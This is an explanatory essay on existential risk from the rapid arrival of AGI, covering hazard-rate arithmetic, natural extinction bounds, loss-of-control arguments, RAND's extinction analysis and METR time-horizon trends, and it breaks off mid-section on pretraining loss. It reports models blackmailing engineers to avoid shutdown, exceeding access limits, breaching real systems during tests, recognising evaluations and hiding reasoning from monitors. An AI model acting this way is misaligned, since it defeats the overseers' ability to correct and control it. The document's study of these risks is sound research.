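# Existential risk from the rapid arrival of AGI, compared with nuclear and biological risk

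## What is existential risk, and how is exposure to it measured?

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or another permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, such as an irreversible collapse of civilisation. Existential risk is the probability of such a catastrophe. An estimate of it should specify a period and a cause, such as the risk from asteroids this century or from all causes over the next ten years. For most of history, the only potential causes were natural. Nuclear weapons gave people the first plausible means of causing an existential catastrophe themselves, and engineered pandemics and artificial intelligence have since become potential causes too.

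Many researchers now argue that humanity is in a period of unusually high existential risk because of fast progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches people across nearly all cognitive work. This argument combines three claims: existential risk is high now, AGI is a main reason, and the speed of AGI's arrival increases the risk. Someone could accept the first claim but attribute the risk to nuclear weapons and engineered viruses, or agree that AGI is dangerous but think that its speed makes no difference. Testing these claims requires a unit of measurement and a baseline.

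### Extinction, collapse and recovery

Suppose a pandemic kills half the people on Earth. If the survivors rebuild, even over several centuries, the pandemic was a global catastrophe, meaning severe worldwide harm from which humanity could still recover. If they never rebuild, it was an existential catastrophe, even though about four billion people survived. If the disease goes on to kill everyone, it caused extinction, the clearest kind of existential catastrophe.

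Newcomers tend to miss the middle case. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher and the author of *The Precipice* (2020), described two versions of it in an interview with Andy Fitch. In one, a disaster ruins the environment so badly that people remain foragers forever. In the other, which Ord calls a "world in chains", a totalitarian regime takes power over the whole globe and nobody can ever remove it. This second version need not involve many deaths.

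Researchers most often set the threshold for a global catastrophe at the death of 10% of the world's population within months to years, according to *No Place to Hide*, a paper on how well different regions would withstand such events. That is about 800 million people. By comparison, COVID-19 had killed an estimated 12.7 million people by January 2022, or under 0.2% of the world's population, according to a figure cited in Baum (2022), *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*.

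The hardest part of the definition to assess is the word "permanent". Ord and the philosopher Nick Bostrom think that survivors of a collapse would very probably recover in most cases. Baum points to a more detailed analysis that is less optimistic, and considers the question badly under-studied. Two people who agree on the chance of a nuclear war can still give very different figures for existential risk if they disagree about whether later generations would recover.

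### AGI and superintelligence

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best people in nearly all cognitive work. This usage is fairly settled. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), for example, refers to AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks".

AGI is less clearly defined. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, lists eight definitions, which differ mainly in what they measure. The charter of the AI company OpenAI defines AGI by the economically valuable work a system can do. A psychometric approach compares an AI model with a well-educated adult across ten areas of cognition, and gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a score of 57%. Other definitions are based on whether a system can pursue goals without being told how, or can automate AI research.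 "Transformative AI" is defined by a system's effects, such as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth, rather than by its abilities.

The date of AGI's arrival also depends on which moment counts as arrival. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists (probably inside the company that built it), when it is widely deployed, and when it visibly changes the economy or the balance of power. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047, and labour to be fully automated by 2116. Both forecasts are now out of date, but the 69-year gap between two milestones that sound nearly alike is a reason to compare AGI dates carefully.

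AGI is a useful marker of where the field is heading but a poor threshold for danger, because existential risk depends more on a system's particular abilities than on whether it qualifies as AGI. A system that could design a dangerous pathogen might fail at ordinary office work and so fall short of every definition of AGI. Another might do most paid work well but lack the independent pursuit of goals that worries safety researchers most.

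### From a probability to a yearly rate

Estimates of existential risk cover different periods. To compare them, researchers use the hazard rate from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with lifespans. The hazard rate, *h*, is the chance of catastrophe per year, given that none has happened yet.

If *h* stays constant, the chance of getting through *T* years is exp(−*hT*), and the cumulative risk is everything else:

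P = 1 − exp(−*hT*)

The exponential is there because each year's risk applies only to the worlds that survived the years before. A hazard rate of 1% a year therefore adds up to 63% over a century, and not to 100%. Turning the formula round gives the rate that a stated probability implies:

*h* = −ln(1 − P) / *T*

Ord's 2020 estimate of existential risk from all causes together is one in six over a century, which converts to a yearly rate of −ln(5/6)/100, or about 0.18%. A risk of one in ten over a decade, another figure of the kind that appears in this debate, converts to −ln(0.9)/10, or about 1.05% a year. The second rate is nearly six times the first because the risk is spread over a much shorter period. If that rate persisted for a century, the cumulative risk would be 65%.

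These rates are averages. The actual rate can vary within the period, but the cumulative risk depends only on its mean. The "time of perils" hypothesis, for example, holds that the rate is high now and will become very low if humanity survives the current period. Extrapolating this decade's rate to the next century therefore requires a reason to think it will last.

### The natural baseline

Whether 0.18% a year is high depends on the level of risk humanity has lived with until now. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, estimated the most that natural causes are likely to contribute. They reasoned from the fact that humans are still here instead of adding up the risks from asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars, because any such list might leave something out.

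At a constant extinction rate μ, the chance of surviving *t* years is exp(−μ*t*), so a high rate makes long survival improbable. The genus *Homo* has survived for about two million years. If its chance of lasting that long was one in ten, then exp(−μ*t*) = 0.1 and μ = 2.303 / 2,000,000, or about 1 in 870,000 a year. Any higher rate would have made its survival even less likely, so the natural extinction rate is probably below 1 in 870,000 a year.

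That bound is only probable, because one in ten is a modest standard of proof and because the survival record covers the whole genus *Homo*. Some species in the genus died out, including *Homo habilis* after roughly 700,000 years. A stricter calculation uses only the 200,000 years for which *Homo sapiens* has certainly existed, and rejects an extinction rate only if it would make survival for that long a one-in-a-million event. It gives an upper bound of 1 in 14,000 a year.

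Measured against the 1-in-870,000 bound, one in six over a century is about 1,600 times as high, and one in ten over a decade about 9,000 times. The choice of bound changes the multiples a good deal:

| Survival record | Chance of surviving that long, at the bound | Bound on natural extinction, per year | One in six over a century, as a multiple | One in ten over a decade, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
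| Genus *Homo*, 2 million years | 1 in 10 | 1 in 870,000 | 1,600 | 9,000 |
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | 1 in 10 | 1 in 87,000 | 160 | 900 |
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | 1 in a million | 1 in 14,000 | 26 | 150 |

Even in the bottom row, the gap between the bound and estimates of existential risk is wide. But the comparison is slightly unfair, because the bound covers only extinction, while the estimates also include unrecoverable collapse.

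Estimates of extinction risk based on humanity's long survival may be biased, because a species that died out early would have left nobody to make them. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled this bias by supposing that a species must pass some further step, such as developing language or science, before it can study its own past. If extinction were very likely and the step happened by chance, the few species that reached it would mostly have done so early, and would find that their history was short. Human history is long, which suggests that the risk was not that high. In the simplest version of the model, accounting for the bias loosens the bounds on the risk by less than a factor of two.

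The record would be weak evidence only if the step had to take close to 200,000 years, which Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find implausible. Modern behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia about 45,000 years ago, but there is evidence of artwork and advanced tools in parts of Africa from as early as 164,000 years ago, so the timing does not look fixed. They also checked the bounds against other mammals. The highest fossil estimate of the typical mammal extinction rate is about 1 in 560,000 a year. That is a little above the tightest human bound and far below the strictest one, so the 1,600 could be off by a small factor without changing the overall conclusion.

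Baum raises a more serious objection, accepting the arithmetic but disputing its relevance to people alive now. The natural hazards may be much the same as ever, but the population exposed to them has changed. For almost all of human history, a solar storm like that of 1859 would have harmed almost nobody. Today it could disable power networks, pipelines and satellites, and estimates of its frequency range from once a century to once in 500 years. A pathogen that once died out with a single isolated group could now spread worldwide, and a break in supply chains, which foragers did not depend on, could leave cities without food. Baum also counts seven occasions between 1990 and 2018 when the explosion of an incoming object from space prompted some kind of military reaction, which raises the possibility that such an explosion could trigger a nuclear war.

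Baum is surely right about collapse. Civilisation is about 10,000 years old and its modern, global form is far younger, so there is no long record of survival to reason from. The objection is weaker for extinction, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had partly answered it in advance. They calculated that for a natural disease to carry a 1-in-1,000 chance of human extinction each year, modern conditions would need to have multiplied the ancestral risk by a factor of more than 14 to 870, depending on the bound. Most of that risk would then be human-made. Although the bound is a sound guide to the risk earlier humans faced, it is a poor estimate of what an asteroid or a virus could do to the world today.

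This arithmetic cannot show that newer dangers are large. Baum uses a standard rule for failures that have never happened, which estimates the chance per period as 1/(3*n*) after *n* periods without one. The rule gives about 2 in a million a year for 200,000 years of human survival, and about 0.4% a year for the 77 years of nuclear weapons up to 2022. The second figure is higher only because the record is shorter, and the rule gives the same figure for the microwave oven, which also dates from 1945. A short record is consistent with a high rate but is not evidence of one, so the case for high risk today has to come from knowledge of the technologies themselves.

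### State risk and transition risk

A single yearly rate also doesn't show a difference in how risk builds up. The Effective Altruism Forum entry *State vs. step risk* traces this distinction to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), and Ord also uses it in *The Precipice*.

State risk adds up for as long as a dangerous condition lasts. Nuclear arsenals are the standard human-made example. Each year they exist brings another chance of war, and halving that time roughly halves the total risk. Transition risk, which Bostrom calls step risk, comes from passing through a change. The clearest case is the first creation of superintelligence, where waiting an extra decade beforehand does not in itself add to the danger.

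Sandberg (2017), in *Survivorship curves and existential risk*, describes a transition risk as "an impulse of hazard". It multiplies the chance of survival, once, by some factor *w*, the probability of coming through. Combined with a constant state risk, the chance of surviving *T* years becomes

S = *w* × exp(−*hT*)

In a hypothetical example, nuclear arsenals carry an existential risk of 0.1% a year for 50 years, and creating superintelligence during that time carries a one-off risk of 5%. Over the 50 years, the risk from the arsenals alone is 4.9%, and the combined risk is 9.6%. If the arsenals are eliminated after 25 years, their risk falls to 2.5%, but the risk from creating superintelligence is still 5%.

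The conversion to 0.18% a year can mislead when AGI supplies much of the risk, because that risk may fall within a few years, which a century-long average hides. If a one-in-ten transition risk were spread evenly over three years, the hazard rate would be about 3.5% a year during that period, and this source would add nothing before or after it. AI also poses a state risk, because powerful systems that many people could copy and misuse would remain dangerous year after year. Sandberg notes that dangerous new technologies generally add to state risk.

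Sandberg points out that, seen from far enough in the future, the date of a transition makes no difference to the formula's result, provided that neither *w* nor the later hazard rate depends on that date. A fast arrival is therefore worse if it lowers *w*, for example because developers have had too little time to solve alignment, the problem of making an AI system's aims and conduct match what its developers or users intend. But an earlier transition would be safer if superintelligence would help to end other state risks and *w* would not improve with waiting.

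## How could artificial general intelligence cause an existential catastrophe?

The chance *w* of safely getting through the creation of superintelligence is below 1 only if creating it could do permanent damage. Most research on how this might happen concerns loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems. *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress* (2024), an article in *Science*, lists an irreversible loss of control among the extreme risks of AI, alongside malicious use and large-scale social harm.

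The argument that this could happen has four premises:

1. People will build AI systems more capable than themselves.
2. The aims of those systems will not reliably be the ones their developers intended.
3. Such systems will have reasons to keep power and resist correction.
4. Once people lose control, they will be unable to regain it.

An "aim" here is any outcome that a system's behaviour consistently works towards. As Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, the system need not be conscious or hostile. A permanent loss of human influence over the future would count as an existential catastrophe even if humanity survived.

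Sienicki and Sienicki argue that every premise needs its own evidence. Because the probabilities multiply, someone who gave each of the four premises a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give the whole argument only a 24% chance. That figure would cover one route to catastrophe, so the total risk from AI would be higher if there are others.

### Systems more capable than people

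Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, is among the best-known sceptics of existential risk from AI. He accepts that machines will eventually surpass people, but denies that today's methods will achieve this. He thinks language models lack a working model of the physical world and will not gain one by being made larger. Other researchers also doubted in mid-2025 that current methods could reach general intelligence, according to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*.

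If LeCun is right, the danger is further off, but the premise could still be true. AI systems have begun to outperform specialists at parts of AI research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to reduce ten known kinds of misbehaviour in other models, such as deception and flattery. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each to develop methods for the same tests.

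That task suited the agents because experiments were short and a benchmark scored the results automatically. Succeeding at it is far from outperforming people at nearly all cognitive work. Still, of the four premises, this one has the most direct evidence, and leading AI companies are openly trying to make it true.

### Unintended aims

Developers train a modern AI system by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well on some measure, rather than writing its aims into it directly. The measure may be wrong. In 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described an AI system that had learned to play a boat-racing game by maximising its score. The boat circled a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and never finished the race. Even with a good measure, a system may learn behaviour that fits its training examples but goes wrong in other situations.

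LeCun thinks better design can solve this. He proposes systems that can act only to fulfil objectives people have given them, within built-in guardrails. He expects engineers to make these systems safe through gradual improvement, as they did with jet engines. But somebody would still have to express the objectives and guardrails in terms a machine can measure, which is the step that failed in the boat race.

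The best evidence on how well alignment training works today comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In 2025 its researchers placed models from several companies in fictional dilemmas, and some of the models blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues investigated the cause and tried to remove the behaviour.

They traced the misbehavior mainly to a gap in safety training, which for the Claude 4 models had consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations and had included little about acting through software tools. They think the model fell back in those situations on patterns in the text it had first learned from, including science fiction about rogue machines, and continued the scenario as a dramatic story. The model misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

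Kutasov and colleagues then gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training. They measured how often each version misbehaved across three tests, which offered opportunities to blackmail someone, sabotage research and frame someone for a crime. Amounts of training text are in tokens (words or pieces of words).

| Extra training | Tokens | Average misbehaviour rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
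| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of examples with reasons | 85 million | 1% |
| Examples of an AI advising users on the users' own dilemmas | 3 million | 1% or less |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on the largest set of examples and used about 1/28 as much text, even though the advice never put the AI itself in a dilemma. It also improved behaviour on a separate automated audit. Training on dilemmas like those in the tests improved the test scores but not the audit results. Anthropic had used this narrower training on the released models Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in unfamiliar situations it still misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

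So some alignment training does carry over to situations it never covered, which means developers aren't limited to patching one fault at a time. How far it carries over is less clear, because Kutasov and colleagues worked with older models and a handful of scenarios. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that models from several developers still misbehaved in newly invented simulations. In December Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

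A model may also score well because it has recognised that it is being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a misalignment rate of 0% on Anthropic's existing tests, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Lindsey's team responded by altering the model's internal activity to make it less aware of being tested.

Many specialists think AI systems can behave decently now and still pose a serious danger later. Evan Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, judges most current models to be "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones. One reason for such worry is that people can still check much of what today's systems produce. Chen and colleagues chose failures with public benchmarks partly because an AI researcher's errors could pass unnoticed where success depends on fallible human judgement. Superintelligence would make that problem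 much worse.

### Unintended actions on real systems

Anthropic has also disclosed misbehaviour outside simulations. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude ran commands on a server without permission, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, or got around limits on its access to data and web pages. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. In most cases Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic considered the practical impact minimal.

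More serious cases had come to light over the summer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models were told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected to the real internet. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had deliberately allowed internet access in its tests of Claude Mythos 5. In 9 of the 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

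Anthropic blamed poor operational security and two alignment faults it named in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026): motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Better training had not removed these faults. Since Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic had been using the training methods that Kutasov and colleagues describe, and at least two of the models involved, Mythos 5 and an early version of Opus 4.6, came later.

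All this supports the claim that developers cannot yet reliably give AI systems the aims they intend, but it is far from a catastrophe. The testers had switched off the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released models, and the damage was limited. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the models seem to have been trying to complete their assigned tests, with no sign of independent goals. One model stopped its attack after recognizing that the system it had entered was unrelated to the exercise.

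### Reasons to keep power

Almost any aim is easier to achieve with more money, computing power and freedom to act. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot whose only task is to fetch coffee. The robot cannot fetch the coffee if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to stay on even without an instinct for survival. Very different aims give a system reasons to take the same intermediate steps, including gaining resources and preventing changes to its own aims, a pattern philosophers call instrumental convergence.

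LeCun rejects this step of the argument most firmly. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people associate intelligence with a drive to dominate only because evolution gave humans both. They reasoned that machines did not evolve by competing for status and mates, so they would have no such drive unless someone built it in.

That is a good reply to films about vengeful robots, but it doesn't address Russell's example, in which the robot has no drive to dominate. LeCun's claim that designers can limit what a system tries to do is stronger. A chess program would win more games on a faster computer, but it never tries to get one because it plans only moves on the board. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise deny that every capable AI must seek power. The danger depends on whether a system makes long-range plans about the world, including the people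 who might interfere with them. But an assistant that could run a company for a year would have to make such plans, and customers would pay a great deal for one, which weakens LeCun's position.

The explanation given by Kutasov and colleagues weakens blackmail to prevent a shutdown as evidence of instrumental convergence, because a model that is continuing a science-fiction story may not be working out what it would gain from power. The real incidents are only slightly more informative. Models broke rules to finish a task, as Russell's example suggests they would, but they did not try to gain lasting power. This premise therefore rests mostly on theory, and a sceptic can reasonably give it much less weight than the claim about unintended aims.

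### Regaining control

People can switch off a misbehaving AI system if they notice the problem in time, can reach every copy and can do without its work, as is currently the case. The 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that existing systems cannot cause a loss of control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). A loss of control would require AI that is far better at carrying out long plans unaided, hiding its actions from its overseers, getting into real-world systems and preventing people from switching it off.

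Oversight is already getting harder in one respect. Developers monitor models partly by reading the reasoning that models write out before answering. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less for monitors to read. Lindsey also mentions that AI systems have tried to cover up disallowed actions.

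Even without concealment, problems can go unnoticed for months. One of Anthropic's four security incidents happened in January 2026, but staff found it only in August, after an initial scan of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it. They then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe. This suggests that people can still find and correct failures, though slowly.

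Sceptics such as LeCun expect people to have powerful AI systems of their own, which could detect and stop any that went wrong. This is plausible if the systems are independent, but they may fail together if they come from the same few companies and share the same flaws. Sienicki and Sienicki raise this concern about any society whose essential institutions depend on shared models.

The fourth premise is hard to defend for systems at roughly human level, since people would have many chances to fight back. It is much easier to defend for superintelligence, because a system that far exceeded the best people at strategy, persuasion and computer security would also be better than them at keeping control.

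### Could AI kill everyone?

Human extinction would require much more than a loss of control. In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer (2025) describes how a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician at RAND studied whether AI could cause it. They hypothesized that people are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed for anyone to describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to disprove that hypothesis.

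The team asked whether an AI could kill everyone if it tried, not whether it would ever try. They did not count a collapse with survivors as success. They examined three means: nuclear weapons, pathogens and geoengineering (deliberate large-scale interference with the climate).

The team concluded that even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would probably leave survivors. The fires would put less ash into the atmosphere than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland.

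The RAND team found pathogens harder to dismiss. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer notes that a few thousand could eventually restore the species. To leave only 4,000 survivors, an attack would have to kill 99.99995% of the world's population. The team thought that a combination of pathogens could be nearly 100% lethal, but that an AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves, while the power supplies and data centres it ran on were losing their human staff. The full RAND report leaves the matter open, stating that "we cannot rule out the possibility" (quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, 2025).

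Geoengineering came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for centuries or longer. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the world's annual output of plastic, could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The RAND team called this "a true extinction threat", though they could not say what AI would contribute to it. Anyone producing that much gas would also have to hide a huge industrial effort from international monitors.

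Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed by any of these means:

- an objective of causing extinction;
- control over key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade people to help it and to conceal what it was doing;
- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it.

They thought it plausible that people could create an AI with all four, even by accident. They also warned that several methods together might succeed where each would fail alone, and that survivors of a collapse would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

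The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) objects that conquerors seldom need to kill everyone. The German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, or about 0.01% of the country's nine million, and the country surrendered. An AI that gained control in a similar way could cause extinction later, by any method and at any speed. The Observatory also sees no reason why a superintelligence would limit itself to the three methods a RAND team had thought of.

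The Observatory is right that RAND's test is too narrow to measure existential risk, because it excludes every catastrophe that leaves survivors. Its example of Rotterdam is less convincing. The Netherlands surrendered to an army that had already invaded, and regained its freedom five years later because other countries were still fighting. Rotterdam shows that a population can lose control after relatively little destruction, but not that the loss would be permanent. The objection that an AI might use unknown methods can't be refuted, which also makes it weak evidence. RAND's work is most useful for its list of obstacles, particularly the need to operate without human maintenance. An AI that depended on people to run power stations and make computer chips would have a strong reason to keep them alive, but not to leave them in charge.

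### Misuse, seizure of power and gradual loss of influence

Other routes to catastrophe involve AI that remains under human control. One is deliberate misuse. Grey and Segerie (2025) argue in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that one determined person with AI assistance could do what once took teams of experts and large resources, such as developing a biological weapon or attacking critical infrastructure. This could happen well before AGI, because the AI would need only the relevant skills. But the obstacles RAND describes apply to human attackers too, and few people want to kill everyone, including themselves. Misuse therefore seems more likely to cause a global catastrophe than an existential one, though a global catastrophe would be existential if the survivors could never rebuild.

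A small group could also use AI to seize power. Rulers have always depended on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom might refuse an order. If AI systems could do those jobs, a ruler would need the cooperation of far fewer people. Solving alignment would not prevent this and might make it easier, because an AI that faithfully carried out its users' intentions would also do so for a dictator. The result could be Ord's "world in chains". But for this to be permanent, the regime would have to control more than one state and survive succession disputes, internal revolt and competition from other countries.

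Humanity might also lose its influence gradually. A researcher quoted in Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* contrasts this process, known as gradual disempowerment, with a sudden "rogue AI" event. Companies and governments might hand decisions to AI because it can make decisions better and faster. People would then lose the skills to check those decisions, and institutions that no longer needed their labour and taxes would have less reason to listen to them. Grey and Segerie add that societies could become locked into the values they hold at the time, and that large amounts of AI-generated material could make it harder to tell what is true.

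Each of those steps could look sensible at the time, so there might be no obvious point at which to object. It remains uncertain why people could not reverse the process once they disliked the results. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that delegation does not by itself disempower people, provided they keep the right to decide, practical alternatives and institutions able to change the arrangement. Competition could weaken all three, since a company or country that returned decisions to slower human staff might fall behind its rivals. A government could change course if it still had trained officials and the legal power to overrule its AI systems, but if it had lost both, it might have nobody left who knew how to run its services without AI.

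## How fast are AI capabilities advancing, and could the pace increase?

AI could escape human control only if it became much better at carrying out long plans unaided. The most widely cited measure of progress towards that ability comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete without help, based on how long a skilled person would need to do them.

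### How METR measures time horizons

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as picking out the file most likely to contain a password, took a person about a second. Writing a script to convert data from one format to another took about an hour, and speeding up a program for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30 took eight hours.

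Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks under timed conditions. METR defined each task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, and estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no successful attempt. AI models then tried each task about eight times, and a program scored each attempt as a success or a failure.

For each model, Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve giving the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*:

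P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *h* is the time horizon, the task length *t* at which a model has a 50% chance of success, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the study, had a horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% chance of success on tasks of about 15 minutes. Those two figures imply a β of about 1, so the odds of success are *h*/*t*. On a four-hour task, the model's chance of success would be about 20%.

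A time horizon describes how hard a task is rather than how long a model spends on it. When AI agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A thousand one-hour maths problems still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could split them up. The 50% success rate is also an average over tasks that vary widely in difficulty. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but among tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time on a third and failed every time on another third.

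### From one hour to 27 hours

Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon doubled about every seven months (212 days, 95% confidence interval 171 to 249 days) across 13 models released from 2019 to early 2025, with signs of faster growth from 2024. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months by November 2026, and time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new, harder set of tasks.

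| METR's measurement | Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | about 5 hours |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours |
| November 2026 | Best public models | up to 27 hours |

The table does not give a reliable growth rate. Its first and last rows imply a doubling about every four months, but its last two imply one only every eight months. METR changed its tasks along the way, and the figure for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

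If the 3.6-month doubling time continues, the horizon will grow from 27 hours to a working month of 167 hours in about nine and a half months, reaching that length in early September 2027. That is about a 6.2-fold increase, or 2.63 doublings. Kwa and colleagues had extrapolated their own trend to a month-long horizon between late 2028 and early 2031.

The date when horizons reach a working month depends more on the doubling time than on the starting point. If horizons went back to doubling every seven months, they would reach a working month in mid-2028. If the true horizon today were only 12 hours, but the doubling time were still 3.6 months, the date would be about four months later. Requiring success 80% of the time instead of 50% would add seven or eight months, because horizons at 80% success have been a fifth to a quarter as long as those at 50%.

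### What could break the trend

The evidence is weakest for long tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR acknowledged that people had completed timed attempts at only five of them. The lengths of the rest were estimates. By May METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on that set, so it needed the harder tasks it introduced in November. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, two timed attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost over a million dollars.

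METR's calculation treats the time humans take to complete each task as exact. A pseudonymous data analyst tested how much this matters by varying those times (ErnestScribbler, 2026, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*). The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. The analyst did not test for bias in how METR assigned tasks. If METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, the doubling time could also be wrong.

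Another problem is that equal multiples of task length may not be equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI models and found that 30-minute tasks were barely harder for them than two-minute tasks. A tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours. This may have made progress look faster while models were in the easier range, but it does not explain the growth since early 2025, when the best horizons were already longer than 30 minutes.

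A bigger doubt is whether AI is improving as quickly at tasks whose results are hard to check. Developers improve models partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three of four measures, but those three were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where checking is easy. METR's November update included tasks that need judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

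AI systems do worse on messy tasks, but they may be improving at them just as quickly. Kwa and colleagues rated their tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as unclear feedback or the need to coordinate in real time. Each additional kind lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points. Yet between January 2023 and May 2025, success on tasks of under an hour rose by 40 points for messy and tidy tasks alike. This evidence is limited because no task scored above 8 out of 16, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR extended the method to areas such as self-driving and general computer use, and found similar exponential trends but very different time horizons.

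The gap between tests and real work is large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's, and Naam finds that the gap is growing. Some of the gap may come from the method, because the METR-style horizons were extrapolated from models' scores on a general capabilities index rather than measured directly by METR.

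Much of the rest of the gap may come from familiarity with the work. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to solve real problems from METR's own software as the people who maintained it. METR's time horizons are closer to the contractors' times, so a model with a 27-hour horizon can do what would take a capable newcomer 27 hours, which an experienced employee might finish in an afternoon. This makes the month-long horizon less impressive than it sounds. A constant gap would only delay a given level of real-world ability, but a growing one, as Naam describes, would mean that real-world ability is improving more slowly than the trend suggests.

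### Evidence from pretraining and mathematics

Pretraining loss measures progress without relying on human task times. In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a lower loss means better prediction.

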